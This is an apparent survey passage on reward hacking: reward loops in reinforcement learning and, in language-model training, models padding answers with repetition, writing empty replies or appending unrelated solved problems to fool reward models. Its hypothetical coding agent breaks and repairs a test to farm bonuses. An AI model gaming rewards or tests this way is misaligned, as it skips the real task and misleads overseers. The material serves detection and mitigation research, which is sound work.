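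### Using the games to check rewards

It is unclear whether anyone has used a mean-payoff game to look for loops in a reward function. The applications that Asadi and colleagues mention are planning against an adversary and reactive synthesis, which means constructing a controller that meets its specification however its environment behaves. Reactive synthesis is similar to auditing a shaping bonus this way, since it also lets an opponent control the unspecified part of a system. But its designer wants the controller to achieve a high average, whereas the audit would treat a high average as a warning.

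The graphs would be larger than those for a single agent. Two players on a 20 by 20 grid have 400 × 400 combinations of positions, and the state must also record whose turn it is, so there are 320,000 states and about 1.2 million arrows. If no reward or penalty exceeds 1, the energy method needs at most about 390 billion checks, which is feasible. Adding a ball that could be in any of the 400 cells would multiply the number of states by 400 and the bound on checks by 160,000.

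Soccer players also move at the same time, so a fixed choice may no longer be optimal. Suppose the robot earns 1 whenever it touches the ball on the side that the opponent isn't guarding, and 0 otherwise. An opponent that knows the robot always goes left can always guard the left, so the robot has to choose each side half the time at random, which earns 1/2 on average. In a turn-based model, the robot earns 0 if the opponent moves second, because the opponent sees which side to guard, and 1 if the robot moves second. A designer can solve both versions to get a lower and an upper limit on what the agent can force. If even the upper limit is zero or less, the agent can't force a profitable loop in the simultaneous game either.

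## Environments too large to list

Every algorithm in the last three sections needs a list of states. A camera image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take more than 10^24,000 forms, so nobody can list them, and an agent will almost never see the same one twice. Continuous values cause the same problem. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles, but it probably never returned to exactly the same position, speed and tilt, so a program that compared exact states would have found no loop.

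To find loops in an environment with too many states to list, a designer has to group similar states and treat each group as one state. Often a program also has to learn the transitions from experience, because nobody can write them down. Both the grouping and the learning introduce errors.

### Grouping similar states

Suppose a cleaning robot drives between a hall and a kitchen. Its first drive into the kitchen earns a reward of 3, because it cleans up a spill there, and every other drive between the rooms earns a reward of −1. In the kitchen it can also tip out its dustbin for no reward and sweep up the dirt for a reward of 1. The designer groups the states by room and draws an arrow for each drive.

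| What the robot repeats | True reward per lap | Reward per lap in the graph of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the kitchen and back | −2 once the spill is gone | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Tipping out dirt and sweeping it up | 1 | no such loop |

The first loop appears only because the grouped graph no longer records whether the spill is still there. The second is missing from the graph because it never leaves the kitchen. Adding an arrow from the kitchen to itself may not reveal it if the designer labels the arrow with the average reward per step there. Eight steps of driving around at −0.2 each, one of tipping and one of sweeping average −0.06, even though tipping and sweeping together earn +1.

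A designer can avoid hiding loops by including every transition, even those within a group, and labelling each arrow with the highest reward of any transition it represents. Every real loop then corresponds to a walk in the grouped graph that earns at least as much, so if the grouped graph has no positive cycle, neither does the environment. However, this labelling also produces more loops that do not exist in the environment.

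Researchers who verify hardware and software call an invented path a *spurious counterexample*. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) tests for one by looking for a group where the path can't continue from any of the states it can reach. The hall is such a group, because the robot returns to it with the spill gone, but the arrow with reward 3 starts only from the hall with the spill still there. Splitting the hall into two groups removes the loop.

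*Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) applies this kind of splitting to games with average rewards. In these games, grouping states can also make a player look weaker than it is. In the paper's example, a player can secure an average reward of 0.7 in the full game but only 0.15 in the grouped one. These checks require the exact transitions. A designer who has only a simulator can still steer the agent around a suspected loop several times and see whether the reward repeats.

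It is hard to know in advance how coarse the groups should be. *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* uses several view sizes at once, from 9 by 9 cells down to 2 by 1. An agent that turns left four times is back where it started, and a small view lets it apply that lesson wherever the surroundings look the same. But small views also make different places look identical, so they contain cycles that the full view doesn't. Random object colours caused the opposite error. The agent treated each colour as something new and struggled in some of these environments until the researchers removed the colours.

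### Loops that exist only in a learned model

Many agents learn a *world model*, a program that predicts what will happen after each action, and then plan or train inside it. A small error in the model can make a loop look worthwhile. Take the earlier choice between a goal worth 10 and a trick that, with probability 0.9, gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated. At γ = 0.99, repeating the trick is worth 8.26. If the model's estimate of that probability is 0.92, the trick is worth 10.31 in the model, so an agent that trains there learns to repeat it instead of pursuing the goal.

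*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable when it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable if the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely. The only exceptions are models whose ranking of all policies matches reality exactly, and cases where every policy has the same value in the model or in reality. The proof shows that if every small change that improves a policy in the model also improves it in reality, the two rankings are identical. Otherwise, some small change improves the policy in one and worsens it in the other, and the policies before and after that change form the reversed pair. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

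A reversal may involve a shortcut through a wall rather than a loop, and it may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also works out when the model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes of any action. Larger disagreements are impossible if

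1/(1 − γ) ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The left-hand side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. If ε is 1, the largest reward possible in a single step, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An agent with γ = 0.9 can then tolerate errors of up to 1/81, or 1.2%. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 1/9,801, or about 0.01%, which is hard for a model learned from images to meet.

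Lowering γ therefore limits the harm from imaginary loops, but it reduces the agent's foresight just as much as it does with real loops. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes another remedy, MOReL, which puts a dead end in the model wherever its predictions are very uncertain, so the agent can't plan a loop through those transitions.

### Searching logged runs

A designer without a reliable graph can still look for reward cycles in a trained agent's behavior. If the agent has settled into a positive reward cycle, its total reward grows with the length of the episode, but its success at the task does not. In the 20 by 20 grid with the one-sided bonus, raising the time limit from 10,000 to 20,000 steps adds 5,000 to the total reward for stepping back and forth but nothing to the total for taking the direct route. Dividing the extra reward by the extra steps gives 0.5, the cycle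 mean of the loop.

This test finds only loops that the agent has already learned. It also needs a good measure of success, because reward that grows with time can be legitimate, as it is for a walking robot. Even a correct potential-based bonus can add up over a long episode if the log records rewards without discounting.

A program can also search the log for the loop itself by comparing every pair of moments in an episode and, where the two states are similar enough, adding up the rewards between them. An episode of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. For complex images, *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as future work, having a neural network turn each image into a list of numbers and searching the episode for the closest earlier list. The designer still has to decide what counts as close, and a bad choice can create false loops or hide real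 ones, just as grouping can. Several laps with the same reward are much better evidence of an exploitable loop than a single return to a similar state. In the boat race, a second lap through targets that hadn't reappeared would have earned nothing.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built a more general detector for behaviour that earns reward without serving the designer's aim. They collected 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Six programs examine each episode. One flags an abnormal ratio between the training reward and a separate measure of the true objective. The others flag a falling correlation between the two, unusual sequences of three actions, extreme scores, odd patterns in the reward, and tampering with the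 reward code. None checks whether the agent has returned to an earlier state.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found unwanted behaviour in 21.3%. On this set, 78.4% of the episodes the detector flagged were bad (its precision), and it flagged 81.7% of the bad ones (its recall). In 1,000 such episodes, it would catch 174 of the 213 bad ones and raise 48 false alarms. It did somewhat better on the category that includes boats racing in circles, with a precision of 82.3% and a recall of 87.1%.

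A general-purpose anomaly detector reached only 72.4% and 67.1%. That comparison may be unfair, because Shihab and colleagues say they trained the detector on the 2,156 labelled episodes as examples of normal behaviour, and by their own count a fifth of those episodes were bad.

The most effective single fix, adversarial training, made the behaviour 47.8% less frequent. Combining it with rebalanced rewards, limits on behaviour and multiple objectives raised the reduction to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. If 21.3% of episodes showed the behaviour to begin with, almost one in ten still would. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results outside simulations, where false alarms are harmful and agents may learn to evade the detectors.

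In 600 controlled runs, frequent rewards lowered the rate of unwanted behaviour by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, and close agreement between the reward and the true objective lowered it by 31.2%. But the detector needs a measure of the true objective, and a designer who has one can often see without the detector that the agent is failing.

### Bonuses written by language models

Designers now also have language models write reward code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that added 0.02 for every forward step, so 50 steps in a circle gave as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.

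Another program added a reward of 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key before opening the door. Opening the door gave a single bonus of 0.25 and ended the per-step reward, so 25 steps of waiting with the key earned the agent as much as the door bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each program for 500 episodes. They raised a warning if the average reward, including bonuses, was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. The language model then received its own code, the training results and any warnings, and could revise the program up to three times. In the run with the key bonus, the first revision removed that bonus and raised success in the trial from 29% to 67%. The final program, which rewarded picking up the key and opening the door only once per episode, led to 99% success.

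A one-time bonus effectively adds a state flag that the agent can't reset within the episode. The bonus therefore can't reward the agent for repeating a loop, though it can still change the best policy.

The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No bonus | First program | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
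| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from general advice rather than from diagnosing the particular fault. The revision request always included a list of common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step. Success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor with this list but no specific warnings, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with the training results alone. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the same advice before their first attempt at each task. None of the six differences between first and revised programs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A designer may get most of the benefit by asking for one-time bonuses from the start.

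The warning could also do harm. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the program recorded a success rate of 0 and issued the warning after every trial. The language model responded by removing useful bonuses. Basing the warning on whether the return was falling or stagnant stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

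### Bonuses for novelty

In principle, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states discourages loops, since every lap makes the same states more familiar. But many such bonuses measure how badly a neural network predicts what the agent will see, and some things always remain unpredictable. An agent that finds a television flipping randomly between channels can keep collecting the bonus by watching it. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) attribute this problem to a bonus that rewards surprise even when the information can't help the agent earn more task reward.

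In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several corrections in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Their novelty bonus was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent by the error one network makes as it learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Agents with this bonus are known to seek out danger in the game, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

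The first correction, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Because of discounting, the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁹ after 4,500 steps, the maximum in these tests. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point.

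Generalized reward matching (GRM) can cancel each bonus with a penalty after a shorter delay. This keeps the penalties small but gives the agent little time to benefit from the guidance. A one-step delay worked best, so a bonus of 1 led to a penalty of 1.01 on the next move. Agents still scored lower than with the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two versions). PIES, which fades the bonus out, did well at first but did worse as the bonus's weight approached 0.

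PBIM and GRM make the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. Forbes and colleagues' method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lets the total depend on those actions as long as the bonuses don't change which actions are best. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. If an action is at least as good on task reward but would look worse overall, ADOPS raises the bonus.

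Suppose the current policy has an expected task reward of 5 and expected bonuses of 2, a total of 7. An action has an expected task reward of only 4 but brings a bonus of 3 now and 1.5 later, for a total of 8.5. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to slightly under 1.5, which brings the total just below 7. The agent still receives part of the bonus but no longer gains by choosing the action over the current policy.

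The proof that this preserves the best policies assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a slightly different one is clearly preferable. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried ADOPES, a version that introduces the correction gradually. They tested all the methods on a single game, with 20 runs per method. All the versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than RND alone, and ADOPES had the highest (p = 0.038 against RND), but a simple adjustment for testing three versions would raise that p-value to about 0.11. The advantage over PIES was much clearer, with p-values below 0.0001.

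Lidayan and colleagues keep the potential-based formula but let the potential depend on the entire training history. For example, the potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited. If it has visited 50, then at γ = 0.99 the bonus is 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49 for reaching a new state and −0.5 for returning to a familiar one. They prove that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the agent can't converge on a policy that increases the bonus by doing worse at the task, because the potential must eventually level off, and from then on the bonus is the same for every action. Many existing novelty bonuses can take this form, and they report that one they designed for Mountain Car improved exploration without distorting the final policy.

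### Penalties for repeating steps

The formula in *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the agent repeats an action in the same state within an episode. The agent can therefore return to a junction and try another turning without a penalty for that choice. It loses 1 on every step of a repeated lap, so a loop remains profitable only if its other rewards average more than 1 per step.

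In a 16 by 16 grid with a key and a door, the penalised agent reached the goal within 10,000 steps, while agents with a novelty bonus based on visit counts or with high starting estimates did not. *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* outperformed the competing methods in three of six MiniGrid environments when learning from scratch, with three runs in each environment.

Whether the penalty prevents necessary backtracking depends on what the state records. Suppose a robot has to carry three boxes to a van one at a time, and each round trip takes eight steps. If the state includes the number of boxes delivered, no trip repeats an earlier one. If the state includes only what the robot sees in front of it, the second and third trips may look exactly like the first, and each would then incur a penalty of 8. With a reward of 5 per box, each of these trips has a net reward of −3, so a robot that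 can end the episode will stop after one box. A robot that can't may still deliver the others, because standing still also repeats a step and incurs a penalty of 1 each time.

An agent can also respond to repetition without changing its reward. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) describes a simple learner that remembers the states it has visited and chooses a random action only when it detects a cycle before reaching a reward. This helps a lost agent without penalizing backtracking. It does not stop an agent from repeating a loop that gives a bonus on every lap, because the agent reaches a reward each time around.

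## Rewards for reasoning steps and the incentive to repeat them

The searches and penalties in the previous section depend on an agent returning to an earlier state, or at least to a similar one. A language model writing out a solution to a mathematics problem never does, because its state is its whole history. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) defines that state as the problem plus every step written so far, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes each new step as attached to the end. If a model writes "2 + 2 = 4" twice, its state is one line longer after the second time than after the first.

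Only one path leads to each text, which is to write it from the beginning. The environment graph is therefore a tree, whose branches never rejoin, and it contains no loops. Bellman–Ford would find no positive reward cycle in it, whatever the rewards. Without discounting, any bonus would also pass the loop test for potential-based shaping, because the potential of a text can simply be the total bonus paid for it so far. (A bonus can still break the rule that the final potential must be 0.)

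Even so, language models trained on rewards for single steps have filled their answers with copies of the same line.

### What takes the place of a loop

Writing "2 + 2 = 4" a second time changes the text but brings the model no closer to an answer. If a designer treats all texts that differ only in the number of copies as one state, the tree of possible texts becomes a graph with an arrow from that state back to itself. The reward on that arrow is the change in return from adding one more copy.

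A *rewarded repetition* is a kind of step that doesn't improve the solution but raises the return each time the model adds one, no matter how many the response already contains. It is exploitable if enough copies fit within the length limit to earn more than the intended response. The copies can be worded differently, as when they all restate the problem or all announce a plan.

To test whether the reward causes some repetition, a designer can delete the extra copies and score the response again. If the return falls, the copies were raising it; otherwise, the repetition has another cause. The model may have repeated itself before this training began. Training may also have strengthened the habit by accident, since an algorithm that rewards a whole response makes all of its text more likely, including parts that earned nothing. The studies below mostly track repetition and reward during training,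 which is weaker evidence than this comparison.

### Sum, average and minimum

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a complete response, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step given the steps before it. Some process reward models learn whether a step is correct, and others learn how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A step that restates an earlier correct one can score well under either kind of model, because it is still correct and leaves the chance of success unchanged. Both kinds reward being in a good position rather than improving it, a fault that potential-based shaping corrects.

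Training needs a single return for the whole response, so the designer has to combine the step scores. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose also that a restatement of the problem scores 0.9, and that the reward model would give the whole solution 0.6 if it were written as one step.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
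| The four steps and six restatements | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| The same solution written as one step | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| The first step alone | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

If the return is the sum of the step scores, any step with a positive score raises it, and without discounting only the length limit stops it from growing. If the return is the average, an extra step raises it when the step scores above the current average, but the gain shrinks with each copy, and the return here can never exceed 0.9. If the return is the minimum, an extra step can never raise it, but the model can still gain by leaving out its weakest step or hiding that step inside a larger one.

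The model often also controls the number of steps. Liu and colleagues write that defining a step is itself difficult. Some systems score every token (a word or part of a word), while others merge neighbouring steps. If a blank line or a tag marks the end of a step, the model can split or merge steps by changing the layout.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

Cheng and colleagues tested the sum and the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it on about 8,000 problems, using a process reward model that had learned from human judgements of individual reasoning steps. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

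The reward model gave planning steps high scores and penalised wrong calculations, so the language model learned to plan without calculating. One response to a trigonometry problem consists of seven steps that each describe something to do. The last step is to add the results, but none of the steps produces a number. The steps are worded differently but are all of the same kind, and each one adds to the total reward.

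With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. But at step 270 the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave these empty replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used process rewards alone. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, also trained models on process rewards alone and found rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With one reward model, using the minimum score as the reward encouraged nearly empty text.

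If the return were the exact minimum of the step scores, a model couldn't gain by repeating itself. However, PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, approximates the minimum with a weighted average. A step with score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low scores count the most. At T = 0.1, the value they chose, the four steps in the table have a return of 0.42. Six restatements raise it to 0.44, and a hundred raise it to 0.61. At T = 0.01, the gain from a hundred restatements would be negligible, but in a test on another model, average accuracy was 42.8% at that setting, compared with 45.6% at T = 0.1.

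The best result, 53.3%, came from also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems. This check penalises empty replies on those problems, but not correct solutions that repeat themselves. In a run on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, wrong answers were long and repetitive for 360 steps without causing a collapse. At step 361, some highly repetitive responses reached the right answer and earned the full reward for it. Training collapsed within five updates.

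Training probably reinforced the copies because they appeared in the same response as a correct answer, not because repetition itself was rewarded. The correct answer would have earned the same reward without the copies, and rewards fell along with accuracy, whereas an agent that exploits a loop earns more.

Cheng and colleagues then tried giving repetitive correct responses a reward of 0. Their program detected repetition by comparing strings of text. The model learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the program missed, and training still collapsed.

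### Splitting steps and merging them

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a reward model that writes a check of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. One of their schemes combined the verdict with an average:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. This scheme gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared. The number of steps rose steadily in training, and a problem that took 19 steps early on took 39 later. The longer solution needs nine steps to rewrite two numbers in another base. It also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and has to discard it two steps later. A single wrong step costs about 0.02 in a solution of 19 steps but only 0.01 in one of 39.

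Even these small amounts can have a large effect on training whenever the solutions being compared all get the same verdict. A failed solution with ten steps, two of them wrong, earns 0.32, and adding 20 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.37. The training algorithm compares 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. If all 16 fail, and half are padded in this way, the padded ones receive +1 and the others −1. A reward based on the verdict alone would produce the same values if half the solutions were correct and half were wrong.

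Under another scheme, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, the model did the opposite and learned to put its entire solution inside one step. The scheme gives each correct step in a solution of K steps a reward of 1/K, and each wrong step −1/K. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full reward of 1 instead of a fraction of it. But nine correct steps at 1/9 each also add up to 1, so the total alone gives no incentive to merge them.

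The algorithm subtracts the mean reward per step from every step, which favours solutions that merge their steps. Suppose it compares two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as nine, and each earns 1 in total. The mean over the ten steps is 0.2, so the subtraction leaves the single step with 0.8 and the nine steps with −0.8 in total. The reward model still tried to divide a merged step into smaller ones, but it typically marked the first of these correct, so the language model could keep earning more than the average.

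Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they subtracted an average reward per step. Their model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps. They solved this by subtracting a fixed amount per token, so the deduction no longer depended on how the text was divided into steps.

A third scheme in ScalePRM ignores the reward for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. It reached the highest accuracy, 44.0% on three benchmarks, but without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions kept getting longer. The reward model judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, which left the scheme little to correct.

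The simplest scheme uses only the verdict and reached 41.1%, compared with 38% for training on known correct answers. At first it failed badly because models attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one they could solve, which the reward model judged instead. In one example, a model answered a question about walking speed with 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, twice, and earned the full reward of 1. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with no text after it.

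With that rule, an extra step has no reward of its own, so a model that already has a favourable verdict gains nothing by repeating itself. A model could still gain by padding a wrong solution until the reward model fails to detect the error. The 2,048-token limit restricts such padding but doesn't rule it out.

Repetition can also occur across responses. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of 16 attempts, training worked at first but collapsed after 150 steps. The models had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Deleting copies within a response would not have exposed this repetition.

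### Rewards that are never positive

Adding steps cannot increase the sum of step rewards if no step's reward is above zero. Conditional reward modelling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has this property. Its reward model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is zero if the step is certainly sound and negative otherwise. The rewards add up to the logarithm of S, the estimated probability that the whole solution is right.

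If the reward model assigns a 1% risk to each restatement, one copy lowers ln S by about 0.01. A hundred copies lower it by about 1, which would reduce an S of 0.8 to 0.29. A copy assigned zero risk leaves S unchanged.

While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems, Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one from an ordinary process reward model and one from PQM, a model that learns to rank the steps within a solution. With those two, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and responses filled with repeated text. In one example, Qwen worked out most of an arithmetic series, made a mistake in the last line and then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

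They measured repetition by calculating the share of repeats among two-word and three-word sequences and taking the larger. A sentence of ten different words written ten times has 99 two-word sequences, only 10 of them distinct, so it scores about 0.90 or higher. This measure would miss the near-synonyms that got past Cheng and colleagues' filter, but scores under both rewards were close to the maximum, so the repetition was obvious. Under the ordinary process reward model, the adding up of positive step scores would explain the repetition.

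Training with conditional reward modelling remained stable without checking final answers. The model solved 77.8% of problems on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the other two rewards and 76.0% for PURE without answer checks.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential, but the policy invariance theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the response, and here it is the logarithm of the final S. Setting it to 0 would make the rewards for every response add up to zero, since S is 1 before the first step. The model would then have nothing to learn from when no one checks the final answers. The method works because the final potential rewards responses that the reward model scores highly. It removes the gain from repeating steps, but the model can still gain from writing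 misleading text.

Rewarding each step with log(1 − h) also leaves an incentive to write less, because each step can only lose reward. Six steps with a 5% risk each reduce the total reward by 0.31, while one such step reduces it by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues did not see responses collapse in this way under their own reward, but they did when they applied a logarithm to the scores of the other two models. Responses also became much shorter when they replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h, although a sum of positive rewards should favour longer ones. Calculating what a model could gain therefore doesn't always predict what training will find first.

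### A critic that repeats itself

The same incentive can arise when a language model judges other models' work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to compare two responses, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. A critic can choose correctly half the time by guessing, so they added a process reward for criticisms that resembled a human reviewer's.

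The first measure of resemblance was recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. Recall never falls when the critic adds another point, and the critic learned to write far too many. The next measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. A critic that makes 20 points and covers all four of the human's has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. The process reward requires an F1 score above 0.5.

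After longer training, the critic began to repeat criticisms verbatim. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while its choices got worse. Repeated criticisms can raise the F1 score if the program that compares the criticisms counts each copy separately. Suppose the critic makes six points, and two of them match two of the human's four points. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.40. Adding three copies of a matching point raises its precision to 5/9 and its F1 score to 0.53, which is enough to earn the reward.

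Wang and colleagues changed the instructions for the language model that compares the criticisms, telling it to check first for repeated arguments. They report this as a practical lesson but give no figures for how well it worked. If the check succeeds, an exact copy no longer receives any reward. A reworded copy still might, although a language model should recognise paraphrases more often than a program that compares strings. The reward's design also limits the gain from repetition, because the critic receives the reward only when it chooses the right response, and the reward stops increasing once the score passes 0.5.

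## Language agents that act over many turns

A language model that edits a program, searches the web or shops online acts on a world outside its own text. *Turn-PPO* (2025), a training method for such agents, defines the agent's state as the full record of the interaction plus the current query. Because that record only grows, no state ever recurs. But the files or the web page can return to exactly what they were, as when an agent adds a line to a file and then deletes it. If the agent's bonuses depend on the file, it can collect them again.

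A designer can therefore draw an environment graph of outside states and search it for positive reward cycles like any other known graph. This is easier with software than with camera images, because a program can test whether two sets of files are identical. Text observations are riskier. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats two moments as the same state if the environment shows the agent exactly the same text. In one of its household tasks, the agent must heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The text for arriving at the closed cabinet is the same whether the mug is hot or cold, so this rule merges two states that should be separate.

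### What a lap pays

Suppose a coding agent works on a program with three tests, two of which pass. It has 40 turns, and in each it can make one edit or submit the program. Submitting a program that passes all three tests earns a reward of 10. The agent can make the third test pass with one edit, make it fail again with a second, and make it pass again with a third.

| Bonus | Breaking the test | Repairing it | One lap |
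|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each successful tool call | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 for each test newly passed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 the first time each test passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the number of passing tests | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With the second bonus, an agent that fixes the test and submits earns 11, while one that fixes it, breaks and repairs it 19 times, and submits on the last turn earns 30. Both deliver working code, so checking the final program would not reveal the loop.

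The bonus for tool calls is even easier to exploit, because the agent can read the same file on every turn without breaking anything. This bonus has the same fault as the per-step bonuses in the reward code that Wang and colleagues studied.

The last row shows a potential-based bonus without discounting, where the potential is the number of passing tests. With γ = 0.99, a lap that starts with three passing tests would lose 0.06. The third bonus also gives nothing for a lap, but computing it requires the history, because the files don't show whether the test has passed before.

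### Potentials over histories

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, define the potential on the history itself. If h is the history before a turn and h′ the history after it, the reward for the turn is

r + βΦ(h′) − Φ(h),

where r is the task reward and β is the discount factor. The history at the end of one turn is also the history at the start of the next, so the terms cancel as they do for ordinary states, and the proof never needs a history to recur. From any history h onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ(h).

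Wu and colleagues give the same three conditions as for ordinary states: the bonus must use the same discount as the return, the potential must be bounded, and it must be 0 at the end. If the potential is a progress score, the bonus on the last turn must subtract the score reached by then.

The conditions still allow a bonus that rewards laps during the run. In the coding example, the designer could use the total of all "newly passed" bonuses so far as the potential. The agent would then collect 1 per lap, and submitting after 19 laps would deduct 20. If the potential is instead the number of passing tests, the bonuses sum to zero by the end of each lap. Both bonuses preserve the best policy, but the first relies on the learning algorithm to connect a deduction on turn 40 with edits made much earlier. A potential that depends only on the outside state is therefore safer.

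In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove the undiscounted version for a controller that tells a language model when to retrieve information, check its work, revise or submit. They also prove that a bonus for a kind of action, such as checking, can change the best policy even if the agent can earn it only on its first step. For example, if a draft is already correct, any bonus for checking makes an unnecessary check more attractive than submitting.

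They therefore trained their controller on the quality of the final result, with no bonuses for particular steps. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points over the baseline on an adapted customer-service benchmark and by 10 points on coding tasks.

### When the progress score is wrong

A wrong progress score doesn't change which policy is best, as Müller and Kudenko argued for scores learned from images. But it can still mislead an algorithm that gives too little weight to later turns.

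Suppose an agent has three turns to answer a question. It can start by opening either a table of figures or an article that repeats the question's keywords. The table leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the article 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A progress score starts at 0, rises to 0.2 if the agent opens the table or 0.7 if it opens the article, and stays there until it returns to 0 at the end. The agent also receives a bonus equal to the undiscounted change in this score.

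| Weight on each further turn | Opening the article | Opening the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

At a weight of 1, the deduction at the end cancels the misleading bonus. At 0.5, only a quarter of that deduction counts towards the first choice, so the agent learns to open the article. It learns the better choice only when the weight is above about 0.67.

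Wu and colleagues found a similar switch in agents that had to guess a hidden category and could first pay for clues from several tools. The task was small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Agents rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Agents that received only the final reward behaved most like the best policy. So did agents that also received a potential-based bonus, even though the researchers had deliberately disturbed its potential.

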